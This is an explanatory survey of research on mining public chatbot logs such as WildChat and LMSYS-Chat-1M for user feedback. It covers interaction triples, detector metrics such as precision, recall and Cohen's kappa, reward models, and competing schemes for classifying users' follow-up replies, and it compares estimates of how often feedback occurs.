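# Mining real conversations for scorable tasks and user feedback

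## What is mined from a conversation?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take in text and produce text in reply. The organisations that run them keep logs of the conversations, and a few research groups have published theirs. In some messages, users react to the model's last response by thanking it, correcting it, complaining, or rephrasing their request. Mining a log means searching it automatically for these reactions and turning them into material for testing and training models.

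Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a Python function that returns the average of a list of numbers. The chatbot writes one that divides their sum by their count. The user runs it and replies, "that fails on empty lists". The chatbot then writes a second version that checks for an empty list before dividing.

A researcher can take a task instance from this exchange, meaning one request with the context needed to attempt it and a way to score the attempt. A tester can give the same request to any other model and run the function it writes on an empty list and a few ordinary ones. The exchange also contains a judgement on the first answer, since the user said what was wrong with it. The user did not say whether the function should return zero, nothing or an error message for an empty list, so whoever builds the test has to decide. The user also did not comment on the second version, and may have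 left because the repair worked or because they gave up.

### Histories, responses and follow-up turns

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) formally defines the unit of mining. A conversation alternates between user messages *o* and model responses *y*, starting with the user's opening request *o*₀. At step *t*, the model receives the history *x*ₜ = (*o*₀, *y*₁, *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁) and produces the response *y*ₜ, and the user replies with *o*ₜ. The triple (*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ, *o*ₜ) is a single interaction. Its last element is a follow-up turn, which is any user message after the first.

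In the example, *x*₁ is the request for an averaging function, *y*₁ is the faulty function and *o*₁ is the complaint. The repaired function does not form a triple, because no message follows it. The same is true of the last response in every conversation, so Kleine Buening and colleagues had to drop about 6,000 of their roughly 20,000 real conversations, which consisted of only one request and one response. The remaining 14,000 gave them around 50,000 triples. These represent far fewer than 50,000 independent opinions, because each history in a conversation contains the whole of the previous one, and a single user can make several complaints in a row.

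Most triples also contain no judgement of the response's quality. For example, a user who has just been given the averaging function may next ask about train times. The useful triples are feedback-bearing exchanges, in which the user says or implies how good the response was. Researchers disagree about how to categorize these exchanges. Triples include the history because the follow-up turn often makes no sense without it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) point out in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* that a dissatisfied user may repeat a request in different words, which can be recognized as a complaint only by comparing it with the earlier request.

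### The two public logs

Most published work on mined feedback uses one or both of two logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2023 to May 2024 | April to August 2023 |
| Conversations | 1,039,785 | 1,000,000 |
| Distinct IP addresses | 204,736 | 210,479 |
| Models | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 | 25 open and proprietary models |
| User turns per conversation (average) | 2.54 | 2.02 |
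| Follow-up turns in total | about 1.6 million | about 1.0 million |
| Length of a user message (average, in word pieces) | 296 | 70 |
| Share of turns in English | 53% | 78% |

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at Cornell University, the Allen Institute for AI and two other universities built the first of these logs. They put two chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where developers host demonstrations, and let anyone use OpenAI's models there for free and without an account. Users had to accept two consent screens, the second specifically about publication. The servers stored single turns, so the team had to reassemble the conversations by matching text, IP addresses and browser details. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, 62% of the opening requests were for creative writing or general assistance and 7% were for code. The team held back 14,743 conversations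 as test tasks for WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests.

The second log comes from a free website for comparing models, run by a group led from the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors could talk to one model, to two anonymous models side by side, or to two models they chose (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023, *LMSYS-Chat-1M*). The side-by-side comparison is known as Chatbot Arena, and the group published regular leaderboards to keep people coming. The group says most users were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models.

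Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, say that people came to LMSYS to evaluate models and to WildChat for daily tasks. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) also treats the LMSYS conversations as evaluation sessions. This is a little oversimplified, because the release includes the single-model chats, and nearly half of all its conversations are with Vicuna-13B, a version of the site's default model. The difference in purpose probably still affects users' replies. Someone who needs working code has a reason to report that it fails, while someone comparing chatbots can move on to the next question.

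The logs differ in ways that a program can detect. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) trained a classifier to tell which of two logs a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they matched the logs on topic, the purpose of the request, the way users follow up, and length, accuracy fell only to 75%. So a feedback detector that works on one log has to be tested again on the other.

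Neither log represents chatbot users in general. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared a later release, WildChat-4.8M, which runs to July 2025, with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They found that WildChat's users resembled Copilot's heaviest users, and that much of the later WildChat traffic consisted of identical templates that look script-generated. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that a filter for repeated phrases reduced about a million English conversations from that release to 248,000. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) instead collected conversations from links that users had made public, covering five commercial chatbots up to October 2025. It has only 142,808 conversations, and it includes only those that somebody thought worth sharing.

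The responses in the two main logs are also outdated. They come from models of 2023 and early 2024, which made mistakes that current models rarely make. Liu and colleagues note the lack of logs for newer models, and the companies that hold such logs seldom release them.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose a person reads 100 follow-up turns and marks 20 as feedback. A classifier, a program that assigns labels, flags 25 turns, including 15 of the person's 20.

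*Precision* is the share of flagged items that are of the kind sought, here 15 of 25, or 0.60. *Recall* is the share of the items of that kind that the classifier flags, here 15 of 20, or 0.75. Raising one usually lowers the other. A classifier that flags only turns containing "that's wrong" will have high precision but miss most complaints, while one that flags every turn will have perfect recall but won't separate complaints from anything else.

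*Cohen's kappa* measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce. Here the person and the classifier agree on 15 turns with feedback and 70 without, so the observed agreement is *p*ₒ = 0.85. But some of that would arise anyway. If each labelled at random while keeping to their own totals, they would agree on feedback in 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05 of cases and on its absence in 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, which makes *p*ₑ = 0.65. Kappa is then

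κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = 0.20 / 0.35 ≈ 0.57.

The correction matters because most turns contain no feedback. A program that labeled every turn "no feedback" would agree with the person on 80% of this sample, but its kappa would be zero.

Kappa also measures how consistently people label feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had two people mark feedback in the same conversations and obtained a kappa of 0.65. Liu and colleagues obtained 0.70 for the same yes-or-no question and 0.60 when annotators also had to choose among six detailed labels. This agreement is respectable, but some of a classifier's apparent errors are cases on which two careful readers would also disagree.

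### Preference pairs and reward models

To train on judgements, developers usually need them in a standard form. The commonest is the preference pair: two responses to one request, with a mark on the better one. From many such pairs they train a *reward model*, which takes a request and a response and returns a score *r*. Under the usual assumption, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the probability that people prefer response *a* to response *b* is

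P(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))).

Training adjusts the scores to fit the marked pairs as closely as possible. The trained reward model can pick the best of several candidate responses, or supply the score that another model is trained to raise. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) observe in *WildReward* that reward models typically depend on large collections of pairs from human annotators, and they try to replace those pairs with replies from WildChat.

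The conversation about the averaging function already contains a preference pair, with the repaired version as the better response and the first version as the worse. Using this pair assumes that the repaired version is an improvement, which the log does not confirm. It also treats both versions as answers to the original question, even though the model had seen the user's complaint before it wrote the second. This penalizes the first version for missing something the user had not mentioned. The penalty is fair here because a careful programmer would have thought of the empty list, but it would be unfair if the user had instead written "now make it ignore negative numbers".

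### Early work on learning from replies

The idea predates current chatbots. In *Dialog-based Language Learning*, Weston (2016) asked whether a program could learn to answer questions from a teacher's conversational reactions. The teacher, also a program, asked about very short stories ("Where is Mary?") or films. Weston built ten versions of the exercise. In some, the teacher only said whether an answer was right or wrong, while in others it gave a hint or the full correction. Some versions included a numerical reward for right answers. The answers in the training data came from a fixed rule that was correct 50%, 10% or 1% of the time.

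Weston's main proposal was *forward prediction*, in which the learner is given a question and an answer and tries to predict what the teacher will say next. In the version with spoken corrections and no rewards, this method reached 98 to 100% accuracy on the story questions. A rival method that copied only rewarded answers had no examples to learn from and scored 20 to 29%. Forward prediction works without rewards because the learner can't predict when the teacher will say "yes, that's right" without some idea of which answers are right. On the harder film questions, it scored 53 to 60%.

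Much of this success depended on the corrections. When the teacher said only whether an answer was right or wrong, forward prediction's accuracy on the stories fell from 93% to 30% as the answers in the training data got worse. Every question also had one correct answer, which is seldom true of the questions people ask a chatbot.

In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) used crowdworkers making small talk with a bot instead of a simulated teacher. Their "self-feeding chatbot" estimated how satisfied the user was from the conversation, including the user's latest message. If the estimate was high, the user's message became a training example for the bot to imitate. If it was low, the bot apologised and asked, "What should I have said instead?", and the reply became training data too. The bot was tested on picking the right next line from 20 candidates.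 With 20,000 ordinary training examples, adding 60,000 mined examples of each kind raised accuracy from 30.3% to 39.7%. With 131,000 ordinary examples, the gain was only 1.6 points.

Hancock and colleagues also tried to spot dissatisfaction with a hand-written list of phrases. Its precision was 0.91, but its recall was 0.27, so it missed almost three-quarters of the cases. A classifier trained on just 1,000 rated examples scored 0.84 for both precision and recall. Training the bot on its own responses that had seemed to satisfy users lowered its accuracy from 30.3% to 22.7%, which suggests that a response that satisfies a user is not necessarily a good one to copy.

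### Feedback that nobody asked for

The self-feeding chatbot still interrupted people to ask for feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues use the term "naturally occurring feedback" for what users volunteer while getting something done. It differs from older sources of feedback in its cost and in what it leaves out.

Paid annotation gives the most complete feedback. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers judged every chatbot response in more than 14,000 dialogues as satisfactory or not. When a response was unsatisfactory, they described what was wrong, chose a cause from a menu and, for some faults, wrote a better response. But the workers chose their task from two the researchers offered, and they had no use for the result. Votes and button clicks are quick to give and come from people who chose to use the system. A vote in Chatbot Arena records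 which of two responses someone preferred, but not why.

A user's reply such as "That fails on empty lists" is free for the developer to collect, comes from someone who ran the code, and includes the reason for the complaint. Collecting such replies also avoids asking users for feedback, which Liu and colleagues consider disruptive. But users write them to get a working function, not to grade the response, so they leave many faults unmentioned, and someone has to infer what their comments imply about the response. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that such feedback is less open to bias than the verdict of an LLM judge, a language model asked to score responses, because it rests on what a person wrote. The argument has some force, but less than it first appears to have, because in practice a language model usually interprets the feedback.

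Improving a model from conversation logs takes several steps, and errors in each step carry over into later ones. Researchers choose categories for the follow-up turns, build a classifier or write rules to detect the turns that contain feedback, and check the output against hand labels. They turn the exchanges they find into either tasks with a scoring method or rewards and preference pairs. They then train a model on these and evaluate it, preferably on requests from people whose complaints were not used in training.

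## Which categories describe a user's reply?

Researchers who search a log for feedback first have to decide what counts as feedback and how to categorize it. Linguists already sort utterances by *dialogue act*, meaning what an utterance does in a conversation, such as asking, correcting or thanking. But they designed most of their categories for conversations between people, and these categories fit chat logs poorly. So researchers who mine logs have written their own schemes, which classify some very common replies differently.

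A user who asks a chatbot for a lasagne recipe and gets one with beef might reply "make it vegan", "are you sure?" or "can I freeze it?" None of these replies clearly praises or criticizes the recipe, so they are a good test of any scheme for categorizing replies.

### Dialogue acts

The best-known set of dialogue acts comes from Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations. Welivita and Pu (2020), in *A Taxonomy of Empathetic Response Intents in Human Social Conversations*, report that Stolcke and colleagues labelled 1,155 of these calls in 2000, using 42 mutually exclusive acts. Stolcke's group had adapted an older scheme, DAMSL (Dialog Act Markup in Several Layers), to make the acts of spoken conversation easier to tell apart. Researchers still use the calls to train and test classifiers.

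Some of the 42 labels cover things people do mainly in speech, such as murmuring "uh-huh" or abandoning a sentence halfway. These labels are harmless in a chat log, but a bigger problem is that an annotator has to choose a single label for "great, but make it vegan". The labels also record little about what a speaker thinks of what the other just said. "Are you sure?" and "can I freeze it?" are both yes-no questions, but only the first casts doubt on the recipe.

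The international standard for dialogue acts, ISO 24617-2, is more flexible. Bunt and colleagues defined it in 2012. According to *Automatic Recognition of the General-Purpose Communicative Functions defined by the ISO 24617-2* (2020), annotators label each stretch of an utterance with its participants, its function, any relation to other stretches, and one of nine dimensions. They can also add notes on certainty, conditionality, partiality and sentiment. The Task dimension covers what the conversation is meant to accomplish. Two dimensions cover feedback, and others cover turn-taking, timing and social obligations such as thanks.

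However, feedback in the standard mainly concerns whether people are following each other. Auto-feedback is about the speaker's own grasp of the other's words, as in "I don't follow", and allo-feedback is about the other person's grasp, as in "no, you've misunderstood me". *The Influence of Context on Dialogue Act Recognition* (2015) counts only two functions specific to auto-feedback and three specific to allo-feedback. Judgements of content usually fall outside both categories. "That's wrong" is a disagreement, a general-purpose function that annotators can use in any dimension and would file under Task here. "Thanks" falls under social obligations.

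Collecting everything in the two feedback dimensions would therefore catch "I don't follow" but miss "that fails on empty lists". A researcher who wants to know what users thought of a response could combine feedback with disagreements, thanks and the notes on sentiment, but there is little data to learn from. *Mapping the Dialog Act Annotations of the LEGO Corpus* (2016) attributes the shortage to the standard's newness and the effort that annotation takes. In *ISO-Standard Domain-Independent Dialogue Act Tagging for Conversational Agents* (2018), classifiers recognised feedback less accurately than any other dimension, probably because the training data contained mostly allo-feedback.

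*The Behavior Gap* (Baidya, Das and Gao, 2025) uses a version of the standard with eleven acts: four kinds of question, statements, commitments, directives, greetings, apologies, thanks and feedback. A turn can have several of these. "Make it vegan" would be a directive and the other two replies would be yes-no questions, so none of the three would count as feedback. This did not matter for the paper's aim, which was to compare the conversational habits of AI agents with those of human experts.

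Dialogue acts can be informative when the research question is about what users do. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) applied a dialogue-act scheme for conversations between tutors and students to people solving Connect Four and Othello puzzles with a chatbot's help. Those who thought aloud tended to do better on later puzzles without the chatbot, while those who asked directly for the solution tended to do worse. But turns with the same "thinking aloud" label received quite different kinds of help.

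### Schemes for chat logs

Don-Yehiya and colleagues started from a list of ways in which users react to a chatbot's errors, published by Petrak and colleagues in 2023. They took four negative categories from it and added a positive one:

- *Repeat or Rephrase*: the user makes the same request again, in the same or different words.
- *Make Aware with Correction*: the user says that the response is wrong and explains the error or how to fix it.
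- *Make Aware without Correction*: the user says only that it is wrong.
- *Ask for Clarification*: the user asks for something that the response should have contained.
- *Positive Feedback*: the user thanks the chatbot or says that it did well.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues wanted categories that a reader could recognise from the text without much guessing about the user's state of mind. They left out Petrak's "Ignore and Continue", for users who carry on despite an error, because a reader would have to check the response for errors to spot such cases. They count Ask for Clarification as negative, but place it somewhere between praise and complaint, since a user who wants more detail probably thinks the response was on the right track. It made up 24 of the 92 negative cases they found by hand, so reclassifying it would remove about a quarter of them.

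In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) study *grounding*, the work that people do to make sure they understand each other. They looked for grounding acts in WildChat and in conversations with Microsoft's Bing Chat. These acts include repairing a misunderstanding, reformulating a request, asking for clarification and asking a follow-up question. In MultiWOZ, a set of written conversations between people about things like hotel bookings, the rates of reformulation and repair were only 4% and 3%, well below those of chatbot users. This is a good reason not to rely on categories designed for conversations between people.

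The longest list comes from Microsoft. Lin and colleagues gave GPT-4 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and had it work out recurring signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction. Their method is called SPUR. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, adapted the resulting criteria for WildChat, with nine of each kind:

- *Satisfaction*: gratitude, praise, acknowledgement, a positive ending, following the chatbot's advice, learning something, humour, sharing personal details, and saying that the responses are "getting there".
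- *Dissatisfaction*: open annoyance, asking for a revision, pointing out a factual error, wanting more detail, disliking the style, feeling ignored, noticing a drop in quality, having unrealistic expectations, and not answering the chatbot's questions.

Some of these categories are hardly judgements of the response. People share personal details for many reasons, and an unrealistic expectation is arguably the user's fault. Shi and colleagues also assign every turn a separate "state": feedback, refinement of an unclear instruction, continuation or new topic.

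Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, use only four types of follow-up: new requests, re-attempts at the same task with feedback, re-attempts without feedback, and positive feedback. Peng and colleagues instead rank replies by satisfaction, from lowest to highest: Explicit Rejection, Error Correction, Neutral Ambiguity, Positive Engagement and Explicit Satisfaction.

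The schemes line up roughly as follows.

| What the user does | Don-Yehiya and colleagues | Shaikh and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Jin and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks or praises | Positive Feedback | Acknowledgement | Gratitude, Praise | Positive feedback | Explicit Satisfaction |
| Says what is wrong | Make Aware with Correction | Repair | Factual Error, Revision, Style | Re-attempt with feedback | Error Correction |
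| Says only that it is wrong | Make Aware without Correction | Repair | Negative Feedback | Re-attempt with feedback | Explicit Rejection |
| Repeats or rewords the request | Repeat or Rephrase | Reformulation | Revision | Re-attempt, with or without feedback | Neutral Ambiguity, unless the user also complains |
| Asks for missing detail | Ask for Clarification | Clarification | Insufficient Detail | Re-attempt with feedback | Neutral Ambiguity or Error Correction |
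| Asks a further question on the topic | No feedback | Follow-up | None, Learning or Insufficient Detail | New request or re-attempt with feedback | Neutral Ambiguity or Positive Engagement |
| Changes the subject | No feedback | Next turn | None | New request | Neutral Ambiguity |

Liu and colleagues, who adopted Don-Yehiya's categories, matched some of them to Shaikh's acts. They equate Shaikh's reformulation with Don-Yehiya's rephrasing and don't count follow-ups or next turns as feedback. The other matches are based on the published definitions and are looser. For instance, a user who writes "that's wrong" and asks for nothing doesn't clearly fit any of Jin's types.

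### Three replies, several verdicts

The table labels the three replies to the lasagne recipe by a literal reading of each group's definitions, with the verdict on the recipe in brackets. Grounding acts don't include a verdict, so that row uses Liu's mapping.

| | "make it vegan" | "are you sure?" | "can I freeze it?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidya and colleagues | Directive (none) | Yes-no question (none) | Yes-no question (none) |
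| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | Make Aware with Correction (criticism) or a new request (none) | Ask for Clarification (criticism) | No feedback (none) or Ask for Clarification (criticism) |
| Shaikh and colleagues | Repair (criticism) or next turn (none) | Clarification (criticism) | Follow-up (none) |
| Shi and colleagues | Revision (criticism) | No criterion (none) or Humour (praise) | No criterion (none), Learning (praise) or Insufficient Detail (criticism) |
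| Jin and colleagues | Re-attempt with feedback (criticism) | Re-attempt with feedback (criticism) | New request (none) or re-attempt with feedback (criticism) |
| Peng and colleagues | Neutral Ambiguity (none) or Error Correction (criticism) | Neutral Ambiguity (none) | Neutral Ambiguity (none), with exceptions |

The right label for the reply "make it vegan" depends on the original request. If the user had asked for a vegan lasagne, the reply points out a mistake. If they had asked only for a lasagne, the reply adds a new requirement, and the recipe may have been good. Peng's definition of Error Correction fits this distinction because it covers constraints that the user had already stated. Shi's Revision covers any request to revise the response and accounts for half of the dissatisfaction that their annotators found, so some of that half probably comes from users who changed their minds.

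Two of Jin and colleagues' examples of re-attempts with feedback show the same problem. In one, a user asks for a 2,000-word essay, receives about 9,500 characters (probably around 1,600 words), and justifiably complains, "i said 2000 + word". In the other, a user who has received 20 themes for a children's summer camp asks for 20 more and adds "make them creative". The user had not mentioned creativity before, and might have wanted more themes because the first 20 were useful. Jin and colleagues then treat the response as unsatisfactory in both cases.

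The AI Observatory, a project that classifies chatbot conversations, labels follow-ups without judging the quality of the previous response. According to Suh and Chang, a follow-up can extend the previous task, retry or revise it, request a variant, or make a new request. "Make it vegan" would normally be a request for a variant. That is probably the most accurate label, but someone who wants a training signal still has to decide whether requests for variants indicate anything about quality.

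A user may ask "Are you sure?" about a correct answer as well as a wrong one. Don-Yehiya's instructions to their labelling model give this phrase as an example of Ask for Clarification, which counts as negative feedback. *FB-Bench* (2024), a test of how models respond to feedback, contains conversations written by researchers, some with a flawed first response and others with a correct or satisfactory one. In some of the conversations with a good first response, the user disputes it by claiming a made-up authority. One of the benchmark's nine types of feedback occurs with both good and bad responses. A challenge is evidence of the user's doubt, but a test builder still has to find out whether the doubt was justified. Shi's definition of Humour includes challenging the chatbot in a friendly manner, so a cheerful "are you sure?" could even count as satisfaction.

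### Follow-up questions

The disagreement over follow-up questions like "can I freeze it?" matters most because these questions are so common. Users may ask one because the response left something out, because it interested them, or because they want to know something else.

Liu and colleagues give a reason to treat some follow-up requests as criticism. Their first example of implicit feedback is "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", which suggests that the plot did not fully meet the user's needs. A careful chatbot would have labelled the axis without being asked. Jin and colleagues go much further. In one of their examples, a user who is inventing a fictional world asks about the cultural significance of wearing a hood, and then asks how different social classes there interpret it. They label the second question a re-attempt with feedback because, they say, it shows which perspective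 the user values. But nothing in the first question called for a discussion of social class, and the second reads more naturally as the next thing the user wanted to know.

Jin's labelling instructions make this kind of mistake more likely. They contain only the user's initial request and the current message, so the labelling model isn't given the response. It can detect that two requests are similar but can't check whether the response had already answered the first. A user who asks again for information the chatbot withheld has a complaint, but without the response, that message can look identical to one from a user who is asking for the next piece of information and may have no complaint.

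Part of the case for counting follow-up questions as praise comes from research on grounding. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) treats them as a sign of understanding, because the speaker builds on what the other has said. Peng and colleagues similarly introduced a Positive Engagement category for users who build on a response with evident interest, as in "Interesting, then what happens if we scale it?" In their instructions, however, they classify a question without such enthusiasm as neutral, and they note that dissatisfied users often ask further questions too.

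But the same instructions make an exception for unclear messages. For these, the labelling model may check the quality of the response and upgrade the label to Positive Engagement if the response is good or downgrade it to Explicit Rejection if it is bad. "Can I freeze it?" could therefore count as praise after one recipe and as rejection after another, even though the user's words are the same. In these cases the label records the labelling model's assessment of the recipe, just as an LLM judge's score would.

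Peng and colleagues also relabel some neutral turns as positive if the user expressed approval in a very similar turn at most two turns away. This added about 12,310 positive examples, an increase of 29%. They checked 20 cases and thought the assumption behind the relabeling held in 90% of them. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

The shares of positive and negative replies depend heavily on how relevant follow-up questions are classified. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up turns from WildChat, Peng's labelling model classed 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. About 14% of the neutral turns that the researchers read were relevant follow-up questions. If that rate holds for all the neutral turns, these questions make up roughly 11% of all follow-up turns. Counting them as praise would raise the positive share from 1% to about 12%, while counting them as criticism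 would raise the negative share from 17% to about 28%.

The safest default is to treat a plain follow-up question as no verdict on the response. This discards some real signals, such as the question about the unlabelled axis, but a researcher can recover them by checking whether the original request implied the missing item. It also helps to record how a message relates to the previous task separately from what it implies about the response, as Shi's state labels do. The researcher can then change the rule for follow-up questions without relabelling the whole log.

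### How well people agree

Several groups had people label the same conversations independently and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa.

| Question | Conversations | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is there feedback? (Don-Yehiya and colleagues) | 68 from LMSYS-Chat-1M | 0.65 |
| Is there feedback? (Liu and colleagues) | about 54 from both logs | 0.70 |
| Positive, negative or none? (Liu and colleagues) | the same | 0.74 |
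| Which of six labels? (Liu and colleagues) | the same | 0.60 |
| Is there satisfaction? (Shi and colleagues) | 50 from WildChat | 0.70 |
| Is there dissatisfaction? (Shi and colleagues) | the same | 0.54 |

Liu's annotators had a higher kappa with three labels than with two, probably because they rarely mistook praise for criticism. Splitting feedback into positive and negative would then leave the observed agreement almost unchanged but lower the agreement expected by chance, since two people guessing at random would sometimes choose opposite kinds of feedback. This raises kappa. When the annotators also had to tell the four negative types apart, they disagreed more often, and kappa fell to 0.60. In Don-Yehiya's data, the two annotators chose the same category in 79% of the cases that both had marked as feedback.

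Dissatisfaction has the lowest figure in the table, which matters because most mined feedback is negative. This is consistent with the "make it vegan" example, which one reader sees as a complaint and another as a change of plan. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) reports a similar pattern in tutoring conversations, where two people and a language model labelled 150 exchanges. Kappa between the model and each person was above 0.92 for confusion, but only 0.65 and 0.67 for follow-ups.

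Still, people agree much more on feedback than on whether the chatbot did its job. When Hicke and Tomlinson had two people judge whether conversations in the later release of WildChat ended with the user's task completed, kappa was only 0.25. Many disputes were over conversations with no real task, such as one where the user said "Hi" and the chatbot offered help. This supports Don-Yehiya's decision to stay close to the text.

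All of these samples are small, so the gap between 0.65 and 0.70 means little. The labellers also had more in common than two strangers would. Liu's were two of the paper's authors, and they followed Don-Yehiya's guidelines. Agreement between labellers doesn't establish what the user meant, since two people can both misread "can I freeze it?" as a complaint.

### Replies that do two things

One user in Liu's data wrote "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step", which praises the response but also indicates that it was incomplete. Liu and colleagues found that only 5 of 443 turns fell into more than one feedback category, and they gave each turn a single label. When negative categories overlapped, they kept the most informative one, giving priority to Make Aware with Correction, then Make Aware without Correction, Ask for Clarification and Rephrasing. Under their written rules,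 positive and negative labels never overlap, so there is no rule for choosing between them in the example above.

The figure of 5 in 443 understates how common mixed replies are, because it includes only turns with two kinds of feedback. "Perfect, now suggest a dessert" combines praise with a new request, but under Liu's scheme it has just one feedback category. That single label is enough for judging the lasagne recipe, but not for collecting tasks, because it omits the request for a dessert, which is a separate task.

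Other groups record both parts. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) allows several feedback tags on a message and has a separate tag for messages with none. Shi and colleagues let the labelling model list every criterion that applies, and in their definition of "getting there" they explicitly tell it to look for dissatisfaction as well. Welivita and Pu label each sentence separately, so that in "Those symptoms are scary! Do you think it's Corona?" the first sentence is an acknowledgement and the second a question. Labelling by sentence would not separate the two halves of the message about step 17, which has no punctuation. Don-Yehiya and colleagues have their labelling model copy the exact words that contain the feedback, which also works within a sentence.

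### Replies to an earlier response

Suppose the chatbot has now produced a vegan lasagne, and the user writes "the first one sounded nicer". The user is praising the beef recipe and criticising the vegan one. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues define feedback as a reaction to the model's last response, and Shi's labelling model also rates satisfaction with the previous turn only. Both would attach the whole remark to the vegan recipe. The triples of Kleine Buening and colleagues have the same limitation, because they pair each response with the message right after it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users sometimes want to revise an earlier answer, but they too treat all feedback as if it were about the latest one.

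None of these groups measured how often this happens. It is probably rare in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, where most conversations are short, and more common in long sessions where a user and a model work on the same document or program. The ISO standard provides a remedy by letting annotators link part of an utterance to any earlier one. But a labeller needs the earlier conversation to make such a link, and that costs money. *SWE-chat* (2026), which collects programmers' conversations with coding agents, labelled users' objections by giving a language model the full transcript up to that point, and found that this made labelling expensive.

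## How often do users give feedback, and what skews it?

Estimates of how often users react to a chatbot's responses vary widely, even for the same log. In WildChat, Shi and colleagues found feedback in 12.8% of multi-turn conversations (those with at least one follow-up turn). Peng and colleagues found it in 18% of follow-up turns. Jin and colleagues classified 31% of user messages as re-attempts at an earlier request and 1.25% as praise. Liu and colleagues labeled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 165 of 179 follow-up turns (92%). In LMSYS-Chat-1M, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found feedback in 77 of 223 conversations.

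These percentages differ partly because they have different denominators. The most useful common measure is the share of follow-up turns that contain feedback, since feedback could appear in any follow-up turn.

### Putting the figures on one scale

Jin's figures are the easiest to convert to shares of follow-up turns. They are shares of all user messages in multi-turn conversations, and 27% of those messages are opening requests, which can't be feedback. Of the remaining messages, 43% are re-attempts and 1.7% are praise, so about 45% of follow-up turns contain feedback by Jin's definition.

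Shi's 12.8% is the sum of 5,447 conversations with signs of satisfaction and 13,582 with signs of dissatisfaction, out of 148,715. This counts conversations with both twice, so the true share is between 9% and 13%. Shi and colleagues also report 35,897 signs of feedback in 628,467 "utterances". If an utterance is a user message, there are about 4.2 per conversation on average, and about 7% of follow-up turns contain feedback. If the chatbot's responses also count as utterances, there are far fewer follow-up turns and the share rises to 22%. The first reading is more likely, because Jin's figures imply about 3.7 user messages per multi-turn conversation.

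Liu and colleagues found feedback in 106 of 148 follow-up turns (72%) in 74 LMSYS conversations. This overstates how often users give feedback, because the conversations came from the set in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. In 42 of them, the user wrote only one follow-up turn, so that turn had to be the feedback. The other 149 conversations in Don-Yehiya's sample each had at least one follow-up turn, so the share for the whole sample can't be much above 36%. If they had three each, about the average for multi-turn conversations in the log, the share would be 18%.

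Don-Yehiya and colleagues also ran an automatic extractor, a language model with written instructions, on both logs. The table includes its results.

| Source | Sample | Labeller | Multi-turn conversations with feedback | Follow-up turns with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | WildChat, 148,715 conversations | GPT-4o | 9–13% | about 7% |
| Peng and colleagues | WildChat, 10,000 follow-up turns | gpt-oss-120b | not reported | 18% |
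| Jin and colleagues | WildChat, multi-turn conversations | GPT-4o | not reported | 45% |
| Liu and colleagues | WildChat, 34 conversations | two of the authors | at least 88% | 92% |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | WildChat, first 1,000 multi-turn conversations | Mixtral-8x7B | 49% | not reported |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | LMSYS, first 1,000 multi-turn conversations | Mixtral-8x7B | 45% | not reported |
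| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | LMSYS, all 334,319 multi-turn conversations | Mixtral-8x7B | 34% | about 17% |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | LMSYS, 223 conversations | one of the authors | 35% | roughly 18–36% |
| Liu and colleagues | LMSYS, 74 conversations chosen for containing feedback | two of the authors | all, by selection | 72% |

### Where the remaining differences come from

Even on a common scale, the WildChat estimates run from 7% to 92%. Different definitions explain perhaps two-thirds of the gap between Jin's 45% and Peng's 18%. About 7 points of Jin's figure are re-attempts without feedback, mostly repeated requests, which Peng and colleagues treat as neutral unless the user also complains. Relevant follow-up questions, which Peng's count leaves out and Jin's often includes, probably make up another 11 points or so. Without these two groups, Jin's figure would be about 27%.

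The rest could come from the data or the labelling models. Peng and colleagues used a later release of WildChat, kept only English and Chinese, and told their model to rely on strong, explicit evidence. They also removed queries of fewer than five words. If they applied this filter to follow-up turns too, their count excludes short feedback such as "thanks" and "that's wrong".

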